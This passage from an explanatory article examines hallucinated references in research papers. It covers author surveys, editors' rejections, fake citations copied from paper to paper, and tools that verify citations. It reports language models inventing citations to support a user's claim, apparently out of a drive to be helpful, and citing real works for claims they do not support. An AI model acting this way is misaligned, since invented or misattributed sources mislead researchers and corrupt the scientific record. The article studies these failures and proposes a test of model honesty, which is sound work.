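New users may also be worse at catching errors, which would raise $m$. People who know a field less well are less likely to notice that a reference is unfamiliar. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those who wrote comparable papers. In the SSRN collection, about half had published nothing before. By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group.

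UA.News reports that Topaz responded to the Stanford retest by pointing to wider use of language models, including older ones. Free services and chatbots without search could have the same effect. Xu and colleagues' results ranged from 14% to 95%, which shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal. But a paper rarely identifies the exact model behind each reference, so none of the audits can test this explanation.

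There is better evidence about how people let fake citations through. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that Topaz began his audit after an AI program he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation. Several rounds of review missed it before an editor noticed. Topaz says such errors arise when an author writes a statement and then asks the AI for a citation to support it. A model asked for a literature review can leave out any work it is unsure of. But there may be no work that supports a given sentence, and a model trained to be helpful may invent one. Queen and Zou's result therefore may not apply to requests for a citation to support a specific statement.

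Some fabricated references are altered versions of real ones. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned in early 2026 that a dentistry paper had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed it as an article in *Nature* and gave a DOI that didn't lead to it. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model, added by accident during drafting. A chatbot may also reword a title when asked only to format references, and authors may not notice the change.

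People often say they check references when they don't. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers. Of those who used AI, 86.7% claimed they always verified its output, but 41.5% copied reference entries without looking at the content. Of 30 reviewers in the survey, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly.

Editors catch some fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them. Grounded AI finds roughly ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. But when Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published journal versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. These findings are compatible because that sample would not include preprints that journals rejected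 for their references. Journals seem to reject many papers with fake references but seldom correct the references in those they accept.

Once a fake reference is published, other papers can copy it. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited one real paper by the same wrong title, presumably because authors copied it from each other's reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that appear only in other papers' references and match no real publication. This weakens the audits, because a fake that several papers have copied can pass the Google Scholar check. A model could also find an invented work through search and cite it without inventing anything.

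### What a low rate says about honesty

A model that cites only real works may still cite them for claims they don't support. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still lacked support in the cited work. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles, but neither Queen and Zou's count of fake references nor any of the audits covers it.

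Software can also prevent fabricated references without changing the model. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He concludes that these tools almost never produce false references, because they retrieve real papers and a program, not the model, verifies each citation. A model inside such a tool could invent references as often as GPT-3.5 did, and users would still hardly ever see one.

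To learn whether a model reports its own ignorance, researchers would have to ask it, without such a program, for a source for a claim that no published work supports. An honest model would reply that it doesn't know of one. Researchers can't learn how often a model gives that reply by counting fake references in literature reviews or journals.
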